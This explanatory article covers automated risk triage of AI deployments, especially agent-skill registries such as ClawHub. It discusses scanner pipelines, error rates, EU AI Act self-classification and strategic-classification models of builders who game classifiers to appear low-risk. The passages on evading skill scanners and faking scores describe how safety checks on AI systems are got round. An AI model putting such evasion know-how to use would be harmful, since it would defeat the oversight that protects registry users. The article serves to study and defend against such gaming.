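# Automated risk triage of AI deployments when builders try to look low-risk

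## What automated risk triage is and how a builder can affect it

Automated risk triage uses software to sort AI deployments into risk tiers, so that those in the higher tiers get closer review. A *deployment* is an AI system, agent or agent add-on that people can use, and its *builder* is the person or organisation that makes it and submits it for classification. Much of the recent evidence concerns *agent skills*, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an AI agent loads and acts on. Builders publish them through *registries*, which are public catalogues that work much like app stores.

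Triage exists because there are more submissions than people can review. App stores faced this problem first. Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025, or about 25,000 a day, and rejected 2,093,244 of them, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. These figures cover all apps, not only AI apps. Apple combines human review with AI, according to its *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). Review delays may be growing. In Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026), several game studios complain of waiting up to several weeks for reviews they expected to take one or two days, and the headline attributes the delays to a flood of AI-made apps. The studios were anonymous and had contacted the site themselves, so this is weak evidence about the average wait.

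Skill registries have grown faster than any review team could. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found that ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, grew from 33,399 listings to 65,175 in 91 days of spring 2026. For reviewers working at a constant pace, the share of listings they could read would have fallen by roughly half. Users did not make up for this with their own feedback, as 77.86% of the June listings had neither a star nor a comment.

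### From features to a tier

An invented example is a skill that reads invoices from a mailbox and enters the totals in a spreadsheet. The triage software first reads the skill's *static features*, which are properties it can find in the deployment or its paperwork without running anything. Here they are the stated purpose, requests for mailbox and network access, and one short script. The software then computes a score on a scale from 0 to 1, adding 0.2 for mailbox access, 0.15 for network access and 0.05 for the script, for a total of 0.4. The threshold is 0.3, so the skill is placed in the higher tier and a person reads it before publication. Without the request for network access, it would have scored 0.25 and gone straight into the catalogue.

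Working pipelines have the same structure with more stages. *SkillSieve* (Hou and Yang, 2026) describes one built for ClawHub skills. Its first stage scores each skill using about 60 text patterns, counts of sensitive operations in the code, and some metadata, and it clears every skill that scores below 0.3. On a $440 single-board computer, this stage processed 49,592 skills in 31 minutes and sent 6,871 of them (13.86%) to the next stage. There, a language model answers four questions about each skill, such as whether its permissions fit its stated purpose. Three other models then vote on the skills that still look risky. If they disagree, they read one another's evidence and vote again. A person reviews a skill only if the second vote is two to one for "safe", and the pipeline treats the skill as malicious until then. This happened four times in a test on 390 skills. Hou and Yang set the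 first threshold low because the later stages cannot catch a malicious skill that the first stage has cleared.

A single rating can decide an agent's risk tier. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), users rate an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as whether its actions are reversible, and a 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the top tier. The paper's example decision-support tool averages 1.42, which would make it low-risk on the average alone, but it is placed in the top tier because it handles regulated data.

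Platforms also attach different consequences to the result. According to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, a skill that passes installs normally, one with a warning stays usable behind a caution banner, and one that fails stays blocked unless someone with the right permission allows it. OpenAI requires skill scans to finish successfully before a builder can submit a plugin that contains skills, and may then run further automated scans or manual reviews. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, ClawHub gives each release a risk level, based on how much power it has when used as intended, and a status that indicates what a user should do. A legitimate skill that publishes posts can be medium-risk and marked for review. OpenClaw and Anthropic both tell users that a pass does not guarantee safety.

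### Who controls the evidence

Some static features are *declared features*, which the platform gets only from the builder's statements. For example, in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, a builder can attach hints to a tool, such as that it only reads data or that it destroys nothing. Without a hint, the default is to assume that the tool may write and may destroy, so the builder's hint moves the tool into the safer class. The specification states that hints may not describe what a tool does, and it requires software to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Dutta and Moharir (2026) acknowledge in *AgentRiskBOM* that their risk score also depends on accurate declarations. They compute it from a structured inventory of an agent's autonomy, tools, memory and safeguards, and recommend using it as a triage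 signal, not as a certificate.

The platform can read other static features directly from the submitted files, which hold nearly all the information on ClawHub. Xiong and Zhang searched the June skills for signs of twelve kinds of privileged capability, such as running shell commands or reading credentials, and got 153,986 matches. Only 450 of those came from a field in which the builder had declared the capability; the rest came from patterns in the text. A match shows only that certain words are present, not that anything runs. The builder writes the files too, but they have to make the skill work, whereas a builder can reword a declaration without changing how the skill functions. A platform can also compare the declarations with the files. ClawHub's central check is whether a release's name, summary and requested authority fit its content.

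Evidence from use is different because the platform or its users record it. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), a paper on sorting the failures of running systems, draws on rule violations, runtime errors and records of human interventions. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub takes reports from signed-in users and checks daily for signs of abuse by publishers. None of this evidence exists until somebody has run the system or skill, or at least looked at it. It can reveal facts that can't be determined from the files alone. For example, Xiong and Zhang point out that the same skill text can give an agent different powers on different machines, because the host's settings determine which tools the agent may use.

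### Four outcomes and four rates

Triage may flag a harmful deployment (a true positive) or miss it (a false negative), and it may flag a harmless one (a false positive) or pass it (a true negative). Hou and Yang's test set held 55 malicious skills and 335 benign ones, as labeled by human reviewers. The table shows how their pipeline sorted these skills before and after the three-model vote. The right-hand counts are calculated from their published rates.

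| Outcome | Before the vote | After the vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious, flagged | 55 | 52 |
| Malicious, missed | 0 | 3 |
| Benign, flagged | 28 | 5 |
| Benign, passed | 307 | 330 |

*Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of harmful deployments that triage flags. The vote lowered it from 55 out of 55 to 52 out of 55 (94.5%). *Specificity* is the share of harmless deployments that triage does not flag, and it rose from 91.6% to 98.5%. *Precision* is the share of flagged deployments that are harmful, and it rose from 55 out of 83 (66.3%) to 52 out of 57 (91.2%). The vote removed the flags from 23 benign skills and three malicious ones.

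The *base rate* is the share of all deployments that are harmful, before any check. In the test set, it is 55 out of 390, or 14.1%, but this figure does not describe ClawHub. The first stage sent 161 of the 390 test skills (41%) onward, compared with 13.86% of the whole archive, so the test set is not a typical sample. This matters because a lower base rate reduces precision even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

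All four rates also depend on what counts as harmful. Hou and Yang looked for malicious intent, and in a final review of the labels they changed one high-risk developer tool from malicious to benign. Xiong and Zhang asked their annotators whether a skill raised a definite concern that warranted human review. This is a much broader category, so the sensitivity figures from the two papers do not measure the same thing.

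### Honest error, drift and gaming

A harmful deployment can land in the low tier without anyone intending it. The simplest case is honest misclassification, where the builder tells the truth and the rule gets the answer wrong. Liu and colleagues concede that different users will score the same agent differently. The score also depends on the formula. When Dutta and Moharir scored 13 open-source agents with two formulas, the rankings were fairly similar (a correlation of 0.73), but the formulas put an agent in the same one of five risk bands only 46% of the time.

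*Drift* is change over time in what builders submit, which makes an older classifier less accurate. Xiong and Zhang tested whether seven simple features, including download counts and number of files, went with a skill's still being listed at a later date. In their partial March data, skills with more downloads were less likely to remain (an effect of −0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1). In June they were more likely to (+0.20). None of the seven associations held up across the authors' checks. Staying listed is not the same as being harmless, so this is only indirect evidence about risk scores, but it does show how quickly a correlation can turn over in a registry that is doubling in size. A change in who the builders are can have a similar effect. Hou and Yang trained a classifier that scored 0.918 on F1, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity, when they tested it on skills it had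 not seen. When they tested it on *authors* it had not seen, the score fell to 0.671. (Dutta and Moharir use "authority drift" for something else, a single agent's permissions changing between versions.)

A *strategic builder* games triage by deliberately changing a deployment's features to change its classification. *Evasion* occurs when triage classifies a harmful deployment as low-risk because its builder designed it to be classified that way. Much strategic behaviour is harmless or even welcome. For example, OpenClaw publishes advice on avoiding false alarms, such as declaring permissions and linking to the source code, and a builder who follows it only to avoid a flag still makes the registry easier to check.

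A reviewer who sees one harmful skill with a low score may be unable to tell whether the cause was honest error, drift or a strategic builder. Better rubrics reduce honest error, and retraining on recent submissions helps with drift, but a strategic builder will respond to the retrained rule too.

### Goodhart's law and the test of validity

This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a pattern in past data tends to break down once people use it "for control purposes". The better-known version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). Xiong and Zhang cite the law as a reason not to build download counts or stars into a permanent registry score.

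*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the law groups together. In the paper's basic model, a regulator cannot observe the goal it cares about, so it observes a measure instead and admits everything that reaches a cutoff. Triage fits this model closely, with harmlessness as the goal and a low risk score as the measure.

- *Regressional*: the measure is the goal plus noise, so choosing the best scores also chooses lucky noise. This happens with perfectly honest builders, and no choice of imperfect measure avoids it.
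- *Extremal*: selection pushes into a region where the relationship that the regulator learned no longer holds.
- *Causal*: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between measure and goal.
- *Adversarial*: someone with different goals knows the measure and acts on it. This is where the strategic builder belongs.

A feature that correlates with harm when builders have no reason to avoid it may stop doing so once they do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a registry receives 1,000 skills, 20 of them harmful, and at first nothing depends on whether a skill requests network access. Sixteen of the harmful skills request it, and so do 196 of the 980 harmless ones. A reviewer who read only those 212 skills would find that 7.5% were harmful, against a base rate of 2%, so the request seems worth flagging. The registry then announces that any such request will trigger a review. Honest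 builders who need the network keep requesting it, while some builders of harmful skills stop. If only four harmful skills still request access, the reviewer finds four in 200, or 2%, which is no better than choosing skills at random. If only two do, the flagged skills are less likely to be harmful than the unflagged ones.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. They also prove that Goodhart's law is more likely to hold when that distribution has a long tail, meaning that very large discrepancies are not so rare. They call the law weak when optimising the measure further is useless for the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. Their theorems are not about registries, but in the invented example, the flag that does no better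 than chance roughly corresponds to the weak form, and the flag that does worse than chance to the strong form.

Triage stays valid if, after builders have responded to the rule, harmful deployments are still over-represented among those flagged and the burden on the reviewer is manageable. Over-representation means that precision exceeds the base rate. If s is sensitivity, f is the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) and b is the base rate, then precision is s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b)), which is larger than b exactly when s is larger than f. Triage must therefore flag a larger share of harmful deployments than of harmless ones.

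That alone is easy to achieve, which is why there is also a condition about the reviewer's workload. In Hou and Yang's comparison of *scanners* (automated tools that label submissions as clean, suspicious or malicious), one of the rival tools, SkillScan, flagged all 55 malicious skills but also 91.6% of the benign ones, leaving the reviewer with 362 of the 390 skills to read.

The condition about builders' responses is the hardest to test, because most measurements come from deployments that predate the rule under test. Hou and Yang could set their first threshold at 0.3 without missing any malicious skills in their test set, because the lowest-scoring one scored 0.35, but the builders of those skills had never been subject to that threshold.

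## Risk tiers that depend on what the builder declares

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, also sorts AI systems by risk. People rather than software do the sorting, but for many systems the purpose the builder declares determines the tier.

The *high-risk* tier matters most here. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I. It is also high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement. The builder, whom the Act calls the *provider*, must then meet standards for training data, keep technical documentation and run a quality management system, among other duties, so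 it saves money if its system stays out of the tier.

Classification depends heavily on the system's *intended purpose*, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. The provider writes all of these but must keep them consistent. Misuse by customers falls outside the intended purpose by definition, even when it is foreseeable. A customer who changes the purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

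A vague description does not help the provider avoid the high-risk class. If its materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft guidelines treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. The system is therefore treated as higher-risk by default, as are tools without hints in the Model Context Protocol. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the examples or the marketing promote the excluded use. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* points out to employers that simply putting a person in the loop does not help either.

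These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A provider can accept that its system falls in an Annex III area and still conclude that it is not high-risk. Article 6(3), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, allows this where the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

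- it is intended to perform a narrow procedural task;
- it is intended to improve the result of something a person has already done;
- it is intended to detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it is intended to perform a preparatory task for an assessment in one of the listed areas.

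All four conditions concern what the system "is intended to" do, but as an exception, a system that "performs" profiling of people is always high-risk. An authority can check for profiling by testing the system itself, whatever the provider intended.

Nobody has to approve the provider's conclusion before the system goes on sale. The provider must document its assessment first, give the document to a national authority on request, and register the system in an EU database. The law firm Freshfields says this arrangement lets providers "self-declare".

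The registration form became shorter in 2026. An earlier text of the form, in Statewatch's *Annex II*, included a short summary of the grounds for the provider's conclusion and a list of the member states where the system was available. The current version, in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, omits both. The provider still gives its name and contact details, the system's trade name, intended purpose and market status, and the condition under which it claims an exemption. A reader of the database can therefore see which exemption a provider has claimed, but not why. The summary was only the provider's own argument, not independent evidence, but it gave outsiders something specific to compare with the product. An authority now has to request the full assessment to see the provider's reasoning.

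The database also has no entry for a system whose provider decides, rightly or wrongly, that it falls outside the Annex III areas. Providers have to register an exemption only if they accept that their system belongs to one of those areas.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The shorter form comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its recitals describe registration as "crucial" for market surveillance but call for simpler requirements. They also confirm that the duty to document the assessment remains.

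The larger change delays Article 6 and the main high-risk obligations. They now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to products and safety components under Annex I from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow establishment of national authorities. As of December 2026, there is therefore no enforcement record from which to estimate how often providers misuse the exemption.

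The high-risk rules will apply to systems on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterward, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If one unit was lawfully sold before those dates, later units of the same type and model get the same treatment. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale in the same design without meeting the new requirements, but an identical tool launched a month later could not. Whether the rules apply to such systems depends as much on the launch date and the meaning of "significant" as on the intended purpose.

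Other parts of the amendments rely less on what the provider declares. A system intended only for convenience or efficiency does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A new ban, in force since 2 December 2026, covers AI systems built to generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers systems whose design or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, unless the provider has taken reasonable and adequate precautions. In both cases, a provider gains nothing by changing the description without changing the system. The profiling rule is the closest equivalent for Annex III systems.

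### One hiring tool, two descriptions

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications. The company promises in its first brochure that the software will score applicants against the job description and show recruiters the top five. This tool is in a listed area because Annex III covers systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates" (as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*). *Employment*, a page of draft examples from the European Commission, classifies such a ranking tool as high-risk even though recruiters can overrule it, because the scores are a primary input to their decision.

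The second brochure presents the software as a preparatory aid that organises information from CVs into a database that recruiters can search. The Commission's examples exempt this kind of tool. The following table lists that example alongside others from the same page.

| Stated purpose | Draft classification | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score and rank applicants | High-risk | The ranking is a primary input to the decision |
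| Search job boards and CV databases and produce a shortlist | High-risk | Filtering affects who is selected |
| Check applicants' backgrounds and give a risk score | High-risk | The system performs profiling, so no exemption applies |
| Organise CVs in a searchable database | Exempt | Limited function with no material effect on selection |
| Confirm accreditations in official registries | Exempt | The answer is only "confirmed" or "not confirmed" |
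| Propose interview times | Exempt | Purely logistical |

The tier depends on how the builder describes the system's output. "Score", "rank" and "shortlist" lead to the high tier, while "organise", "confirm" and "schedule" lead out of it. Calling a tool "preparatory" affects its tier less than one might expect. The Commission counts a tool that produces a shortlist as high-risk, even though a shortlist is preparatory to a hiring decision in the everyday sense.

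The boundaries between the four conditions are not entirely clear, even in the official examples. The entry on organising CVs describes the work as a "narrow procedural" task, which is the first condition, but cites the provision for the fourth, on preparatory tasks. This is probably a mistake, but a provider could honestly register either condition for the same product, so an automated check should give little weight to which one the provider chose.

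An authority could first compare the second brochure with the instructions, the technical documentation and the written assessment. If the instructions still explain how to interpret a match score, they conflict with the brochure. The authority could then run the software on sample CVs to see whether search results appear in order of suitability, whether some applicants never appear, and whether the software evaluates applicants' personal traits, which may amount to profiling. Employers' records could show whether recruiters ever open applications far down the list. It would also matter whether the database supplies other tools. According to Freshfields, the draft lets a component stay outside the high-risk tier only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose, so a CV organiser that supplies a ranking tool would not qualify.

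### A favourable reading and a lie

If those checks show that the company has removed the ranking function, the second brochure is true, and the rule has led the company to sell a less risky product.

They could also show that recruiters search a database whose results appear in order of match, and that the company discloses this in its documents but describes it as preparation. That is a *favourable reading*, because the facts are accurate but the company has chosen the interpretation that puts its product in the lower tier. The reading would probably fail under the draft guidelines, since the order affects which applicants recruiters see. But if the old ranking screen is still there and the company denies it in its documents, the company has told a *lie* about what the software does.

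Lies and favourable readings call for different remedies. Inspecting the product can expose a lie, but it will not settle whether a favourable reading is right, because the parties already agree on the facts. Clearer definitions and more worked examples leave less room for favourable readings but do little about lies. A triage tool that uses only the registered purpose and the claimed condition would receive the same entry in all three cases.

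Numerical thresholds encourage similar behaviour. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares developers who keep their reported computing power under a regulatory limit with people who split financial transactions to stay below a reporting limit.

Under the Act's procedure in the European Commission's *Article 80*, an authority with "sufficient reason" to doubt an exemption evaluates the system and, if it finds the system high-risk, orders the provider to comply. The provider faces fines if it fails to comply in time, or if it misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements. Because the second ground depends on motive, a provider could state every fact correctly and still face a fine for an interpretation it adopted only to escape the rules. Motive may be hard to prove, since a company that misclassified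 its system by mistake and one that did so deliberately can produce much the same written assessment.

### What a missing notice means in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 2023, requires employers that use an automated employment decision tool to obtain an independent bias audit, publish a summary of it and notify candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a person's discretionary decision, and employers largely judge for themselves whether theirs do.

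An outsider who finds neither an audit nor a notice on an employer's website therefore learns little. The employer may not use such a tool. It may use one but have concluded, whether correctly, mistakenly or self-servingly, that its recruiters' judgement outweighs the score. It may have put the notice in the job advertisement instead, or it may be ignoring the law. Even a clear breach may not be evasion, because an employer that has never heard of the law isn't trying to get around it.

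The number of employers with missing notices is at most an upper limit on the number of evaders among those checked. To estimate how often self-classification fails, an investigator would have to determine which employers use covered tools by examining the tools and how recruiters use them. A missing entry in the EU database will be just as ambiguous once the high-risk rules apply.

### The case for self-classification

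The most obvious argument for relying on the builder's declaration is that it saves time and money. The exempt examples in the Commission's list include a tool that emails applicants to acknowledge their application. Approving every such tool before release would be a poor use of officials' time and a burden on the small companies that make up most of the EU's businesses. The provider also knows the system better than an outsider, at least at first.

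Supporters can add that the provider's declaration is not final, because an authority can inspect the system later. The provider's name and address are also on record, and it has committed itself in writing. The 2026 amendments set out inspection powers for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. With some exceptions, the Office supervises AI systems built on general-purpose models from the same company or group, as well as those in very large online platforms and search engines. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and order a company to give access to its systems and explain them. A company can be fined for misleading answers, and one that resists an inspection faces further payments of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day.

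National authorities would instead be responsible for most hiring tools from small vendors, and the slow creation of these authorities helped delay the rules. They also need a reason to open an evaluation, and the shortened database entry gives them fewer clues. The theory of audits and penalties addresses how likely an inspection must be, and how large the fine, to make honesty the better choice for a company. In practice, the threat will most influence companies with customers, assets and a reputation to protect. They risk a fine and the loss of contracts if they lie, so they have good reason to confine themselves to favourable readings.

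An anonymous builder who publishes a malicious agent skill has much less to lose than an identifiable one. A fine means little to somebody the authority cannot identify, and a builder who already intends to steal data is unlikely to worry about making a false statement of purpose. If a registry blocks the account, the builder may be able to open another. A declared purpose is therefore better evidence when it comes from a builder who can be found and held responsible for it. A triage system that gives every declaration the same weight will trust anonymous builders too much.

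## How a builder responds to a known classification rule

How far a builder will go to reach the low-risk tier depends on what that tier is worth and how much money and effort it takes to make the deployment look as if it belongs there. Strategic classification, a branch of machine learning theory, studies this trade-off. In its models, people who know something about the rule that will classify them change their features in response. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem its standard form. Its opening example is a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home, which correlates strongly with success at school. Books are fairly cheap, so parents who know the rule can buy books that nobody reads to improve their child's chance of admission.

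### The game

Hardt and colleagues call the two players Jury and Contestant. In triage, they are the registry and the builder. The registry moves first by publishing a classifier f, which assigns +1 (here, the low-risk tier) or −1 (a flag) to every possible set of features. The builder, who knows f, starts with features x and may change them to y at a cost of c(x, y). The registry then applies f to y. The change does not affect whether the deployment is harmless, which depends only on x.

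The registry's payoff is the probability that its verdict on the submitted features matches the truth about the original ones. The builder's payoff is the verdict minus the cost, f(y) − c(x, y), and the *best response* is the y that maximizes this payoff.

A builder gains 2 by moving a deployment from a flag (−1) to a pass (+1). A builder whose deployment already passes has nothing to gain and leaves it alone. A builder facing a flag looks for the lowest-cost features that would pass and adopts them if they cost less than 2. At a cost of exactly 2, the builder would break even and, in the model, changes nothing. The published rule therefore admits every deployment that already passes and every deployment that can be made to pass at a cost below 2.

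The registry commits to a rule first (economists call this a Stackelberg game), so it can work out in advance how builders will respond and choose the rule that makes the fewest errors after they do. The registry's payoff is accuracy, which treats a missed harmful deployment and a flagged harmless one as equally bad. If 2% of deployments are harmful, a rule that flags nothing is 98% accurate, so a real registry would want to weight the errors differently.

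### How far the threshold has to move

Suppose a registry scores skills for apparent safety, and a skill is acceptable if its true score, before any faking, is above 5. If nobody faked anything, the registry could pass every skill that scored above 5. Now suppose each faked point costs the builder 0.5, and the builder is willing to spend anything less than 2 in total. The builder can then add just under 4 points, so a skill with a true score of 2 would pass under this rule.

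The registry should move its threshold to 9. A builder whose skill has a true score of 5 would then have to fake four points, at a cost of exactly 2, and wouldn't do it. A builder whose skill has a true score of 5.1 needs only 3.9 points, at a cost of 1.95, and would fake them. The registry then passes every acceptable skill and flags every unacceptable one, even though many of the scores are false. However, all the skills with true scores between 5 and 9 now show exactly 9, so a reviewer can no longer rank them.

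If a faked point costs only 0.1, a builder will fake nearly 20 of them, and the threshold has to rise to 25. In theory, the higher threshold works just as well. But many scales have a maximum score, and Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, point out that a fixed threshold can fail when it would need to be above that maximum. The table shows what happens if no score can exceed 10 and the registry uses the threshold it needs, or 10 if the threshold it needs is higher than that.

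| Cost per faked point | Points a builder will fake | Threshold needed | True scores that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | just under 4 | 9 | above 5 |
| 0.4 | just under 5 | 10 | above 5 |
| 0.25 | just under 8 | 13 | above 2 |
| 0.1 | just under 20 | 25 | all |

A lower cost of faking also magnifies the effect of any error in estimating that cost, even on a scale with no upper end. If the registry estimates the cost at 0.5 per point and it is actually 0.4, a threshold of 9 passes true scores above 4 instead of above 5. If the registry estimates 0.1 and the cost is actually 0.08, the same proportional error, builders can fake nearly 25 points, and a threshold of 25 passes every true score above 0. As the cost approaches zero, smaller and smaller errors are enough to ruin the rule. At zero, any builder can show any score, so the score carries no information about the skill.

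A stated purpose that nobody checks is close to the zero-cost case, whereas giving up a permission may cost the builder a function. (Audits raise the cost of a false statement by another route, through penalties.)

### When the best rule is easy to find

In the example, the cost depends only on how much higher the new score is than the old one. Hardt and colleagues generalise this to *separable* costs, which have the form

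c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}.

Here c₂(y) is the cost of having features y, and c₁(x) is the amount subtracted from that cost for a builder who starts at x. The definition also requires every value of c₁ to be a value of c₂, so a builder always has an option with zero cost. In the example, both functions equal half the score.

For separable costs, an efficient algorithm can provably find a nearly optimal rule. A builder who moves at all will move to the least costly features that pass, so two rules that share those features admit exactly the same builders. The registry therefore only needs to search for a single number t and pass any features y for which c₂(y) is at least t. The algorithm takes a sample of deployments whose true class is known, works out which of them would reach each candidate threshold, and keeps the threshold with the fewest errors. With enough examples, its accuracy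 is very likely to be as close as desired to that of the best possible rule.

This works even if the true boundary between harmless and harmful deployments is too complicated for any efficient algorithm to learn. Builders' responses to the rule blur the fine detail of that boundary, so the registry gains nothing from learning that detail.

However, the guarantee is relative to the best fixed rule. In the bottom row of the table, that rule either passes everything or flags everything, and the algorithm will find whichever of the two is more accurate.

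Costs are not always separable. Making a mail tool look like a calendar tool may take a lot of work, and so may the reverse, so the work needed to reach either set of features depends on where a builder starts. If the registry passes a particular set of features, it lets in every builder, harmless or harmful, who can reach that set with little enough work. The groups let in by different sets overlap, so the registry has to consider the sets in combination when choosing which to pass. Hardt and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. This holds even if the registry knows the true class of every deployment and accepts an answer within a small margin of the best, where the margin shrinks as the population grows.

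Settling for a rule that merely can't be improved by small changes doesn't help in general. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, show that it is also hard to find a rule that no change to a single verdict would improve. (The technical term is PLS-hard, which puts the task among local search problems that probably have no efficient solution.)

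Both results concern the worst case, so a particular registry's problem may be much easier. Hardt and colleagues also give an algorithm for cost functions that are the minimum of k separable ones, as when a builder can choose the lowest-cost of k ways to change a feature. Its running time grows exponentially with k, so it is practical only when k is small.

### The Apontador experiment

Hardt and colleagues tried their method on a data set of 7,076 tips from Apontador, a Brazilian social network where people post about places. Half of the tips were spam. Out of 60 features, they kept the 15 that best distinguished spam from genuine tips and gave each an assumed cost.

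These costs mostly represent lost revenue rather than effort. A spammer can delete a link in a second, but the message may no longer earn anything without it. In the cost model, seven features, including the numbers of links and phone numbers, were costly to reduce. Four, including the number of followers, were costly to increase, and another four, including the number of words, cost a tenth as much to increase.

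The algorithm was compared with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that separates two groups with a straight boundary and does not account for gaming. The SVM would have done very badly if the algorithm's assumed costs had been exactly right, so the experiment used a harder test for the algorithm. The simulated spammers had a different cost function from the algorithm's, with randomly altered weights and an extra term that the algorithm could not represent. The experiment also varied how far spammers would go. The algorithm still beat the SVM, even when there was only a little gaming. A hybrid that mixed in the SVM's weights was more accurate over a range of settings.

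The tips were real, but no spammers took part in the experiment. The authors calculated the gaming themselves by moving tips to their best responses, under costs that they had also chosen and that they call "rather arbitrary". The experiment is decent evidence that a registry can plan for gaming without knowing the costs precisely if builders behave roughly as in the model, but it did not test whether they do.

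### What honest builders pay

In the threshold example, raising the threshold from 5 to 9 kept out every unacceptable skill, but it also made some honest builders gain points they should not have needed. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) calls this the *social burden* of a rule, defined as the average cost that people who deserve to pass would have to incur to pass, whether or not they end up incurring it.

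Suppose five harmless skills have true scores of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, the threshold is 9, and raising a score costs 0.5 a point. Their builders need to spend 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 to reach the threshold, so the average burden is 0.6. A threshold of 7 would reduce it to 0.1, but would also let in unacceptable skills with true scores above 3.

Milli and colleagues prove that this conflict is general for a broad class of cost functions, in which the cost rises the more qualified someone tries to look and is zero for looking less qualified. They start from the threshold that would be most accurate if nobody gamed. Any rule that is more accurate than this one under gaming must have a higher threshold and a higher burden. All the sensible compromises lie in the range from that threshold to the most accurate one under gaming. The standard solution of Hardt and colleagues is at the top of this range,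 with the greatest accuracy and the greatest burden.

They also suggest raising the threshold gradually, because people need time to learn how a rule works. Their example is a group of self-published romance authors who used private chats to swap advice on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. A registry that raised its threshold straight to 9 would burden honest builders before many others had learned to fake anything.

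The burden falls more heavily on some builders than on others. If raising a score by one point costs a lone developer twice as much as it costs a company, perhaps because the company already employs someone to write documentation, the burden on lone developers is 1.2 instead of 0.6. Developers whose skills have true scores of 6 or 7 will not raise them, because passing would cost 3 or 2, and the registry will flag their harmless skills. Milli and colleagues prove that such a gap never shrinks, and generally widens, as the threshold rises. They found the same pattern in 301,536 US credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did, so a higher threshold increased the difference in burden between the two groups. The scores and repayments were real, but the cost of raising a score was again assumed.

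The burden a rule places on builders is easier to justify if the money they spend makes their systems safer. Milli and colleagues deliberately leave out this possibility, as do Hardt and colleagues, since people in both models change only how they appear. The company that removed the ranking function from its hiring tool is a counterexample because it changed what the tool does.

### Keeping the rule secret

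The obvious alternative is to keep the rule secret. Hardt and colleagues doubt that it can stay secret, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from past decisions. Later researchers have studied whether secrecy helps in the meantime.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a decision-maker who adopts a gaming-resistant rule and then hides it. People estimate the rule from a sample of verdicts and respond to their estimate. The *price of opacity* is the error rate when the rule is hidden minus the error rate when the same rule is public. The paper proves that whenever secrecy changes a verdict, it changes it from acceptance to rejection.

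Whether secrecy helps or hurts depends on which skills the public rule would have let in. In the example, a public threshold of 9 already keeps out every unacceptable skill, so any additional skills that secrecy flags are harmless. If the registry had set the threshold too low, at 7, the public rule would pass some skills with true scores between 3 and 5, and secrecy might stop a few of them. Ghalme and colleagues find that the price of opacity can therefore be negative. It is certain to be positive if the share of people whose verdict secrecy changes is more than twice the public rule's error rate.

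Hiding the rule can add many classification errors even when builders estimate it well, because they raise their scores only as far as they think they need to. A builder with a true score of 6 who believes the threshold is 8.9 will spend 1.45 to reach it and still be flagged. In a simulation with a single feature, the added error levelled off at about 30 percentage points even though the estimates were almost perfect. On 20,222 real loan applications, with simulated gaming, it was about 9 points when applicants had seen few verdicts and still about 4 when each had seen 4,096. Applicants with few connections on the lending site had less to learn from and did worse. On a registry, newcomers would be in that position, while a persistent attacker would have had more chances to see what passes.

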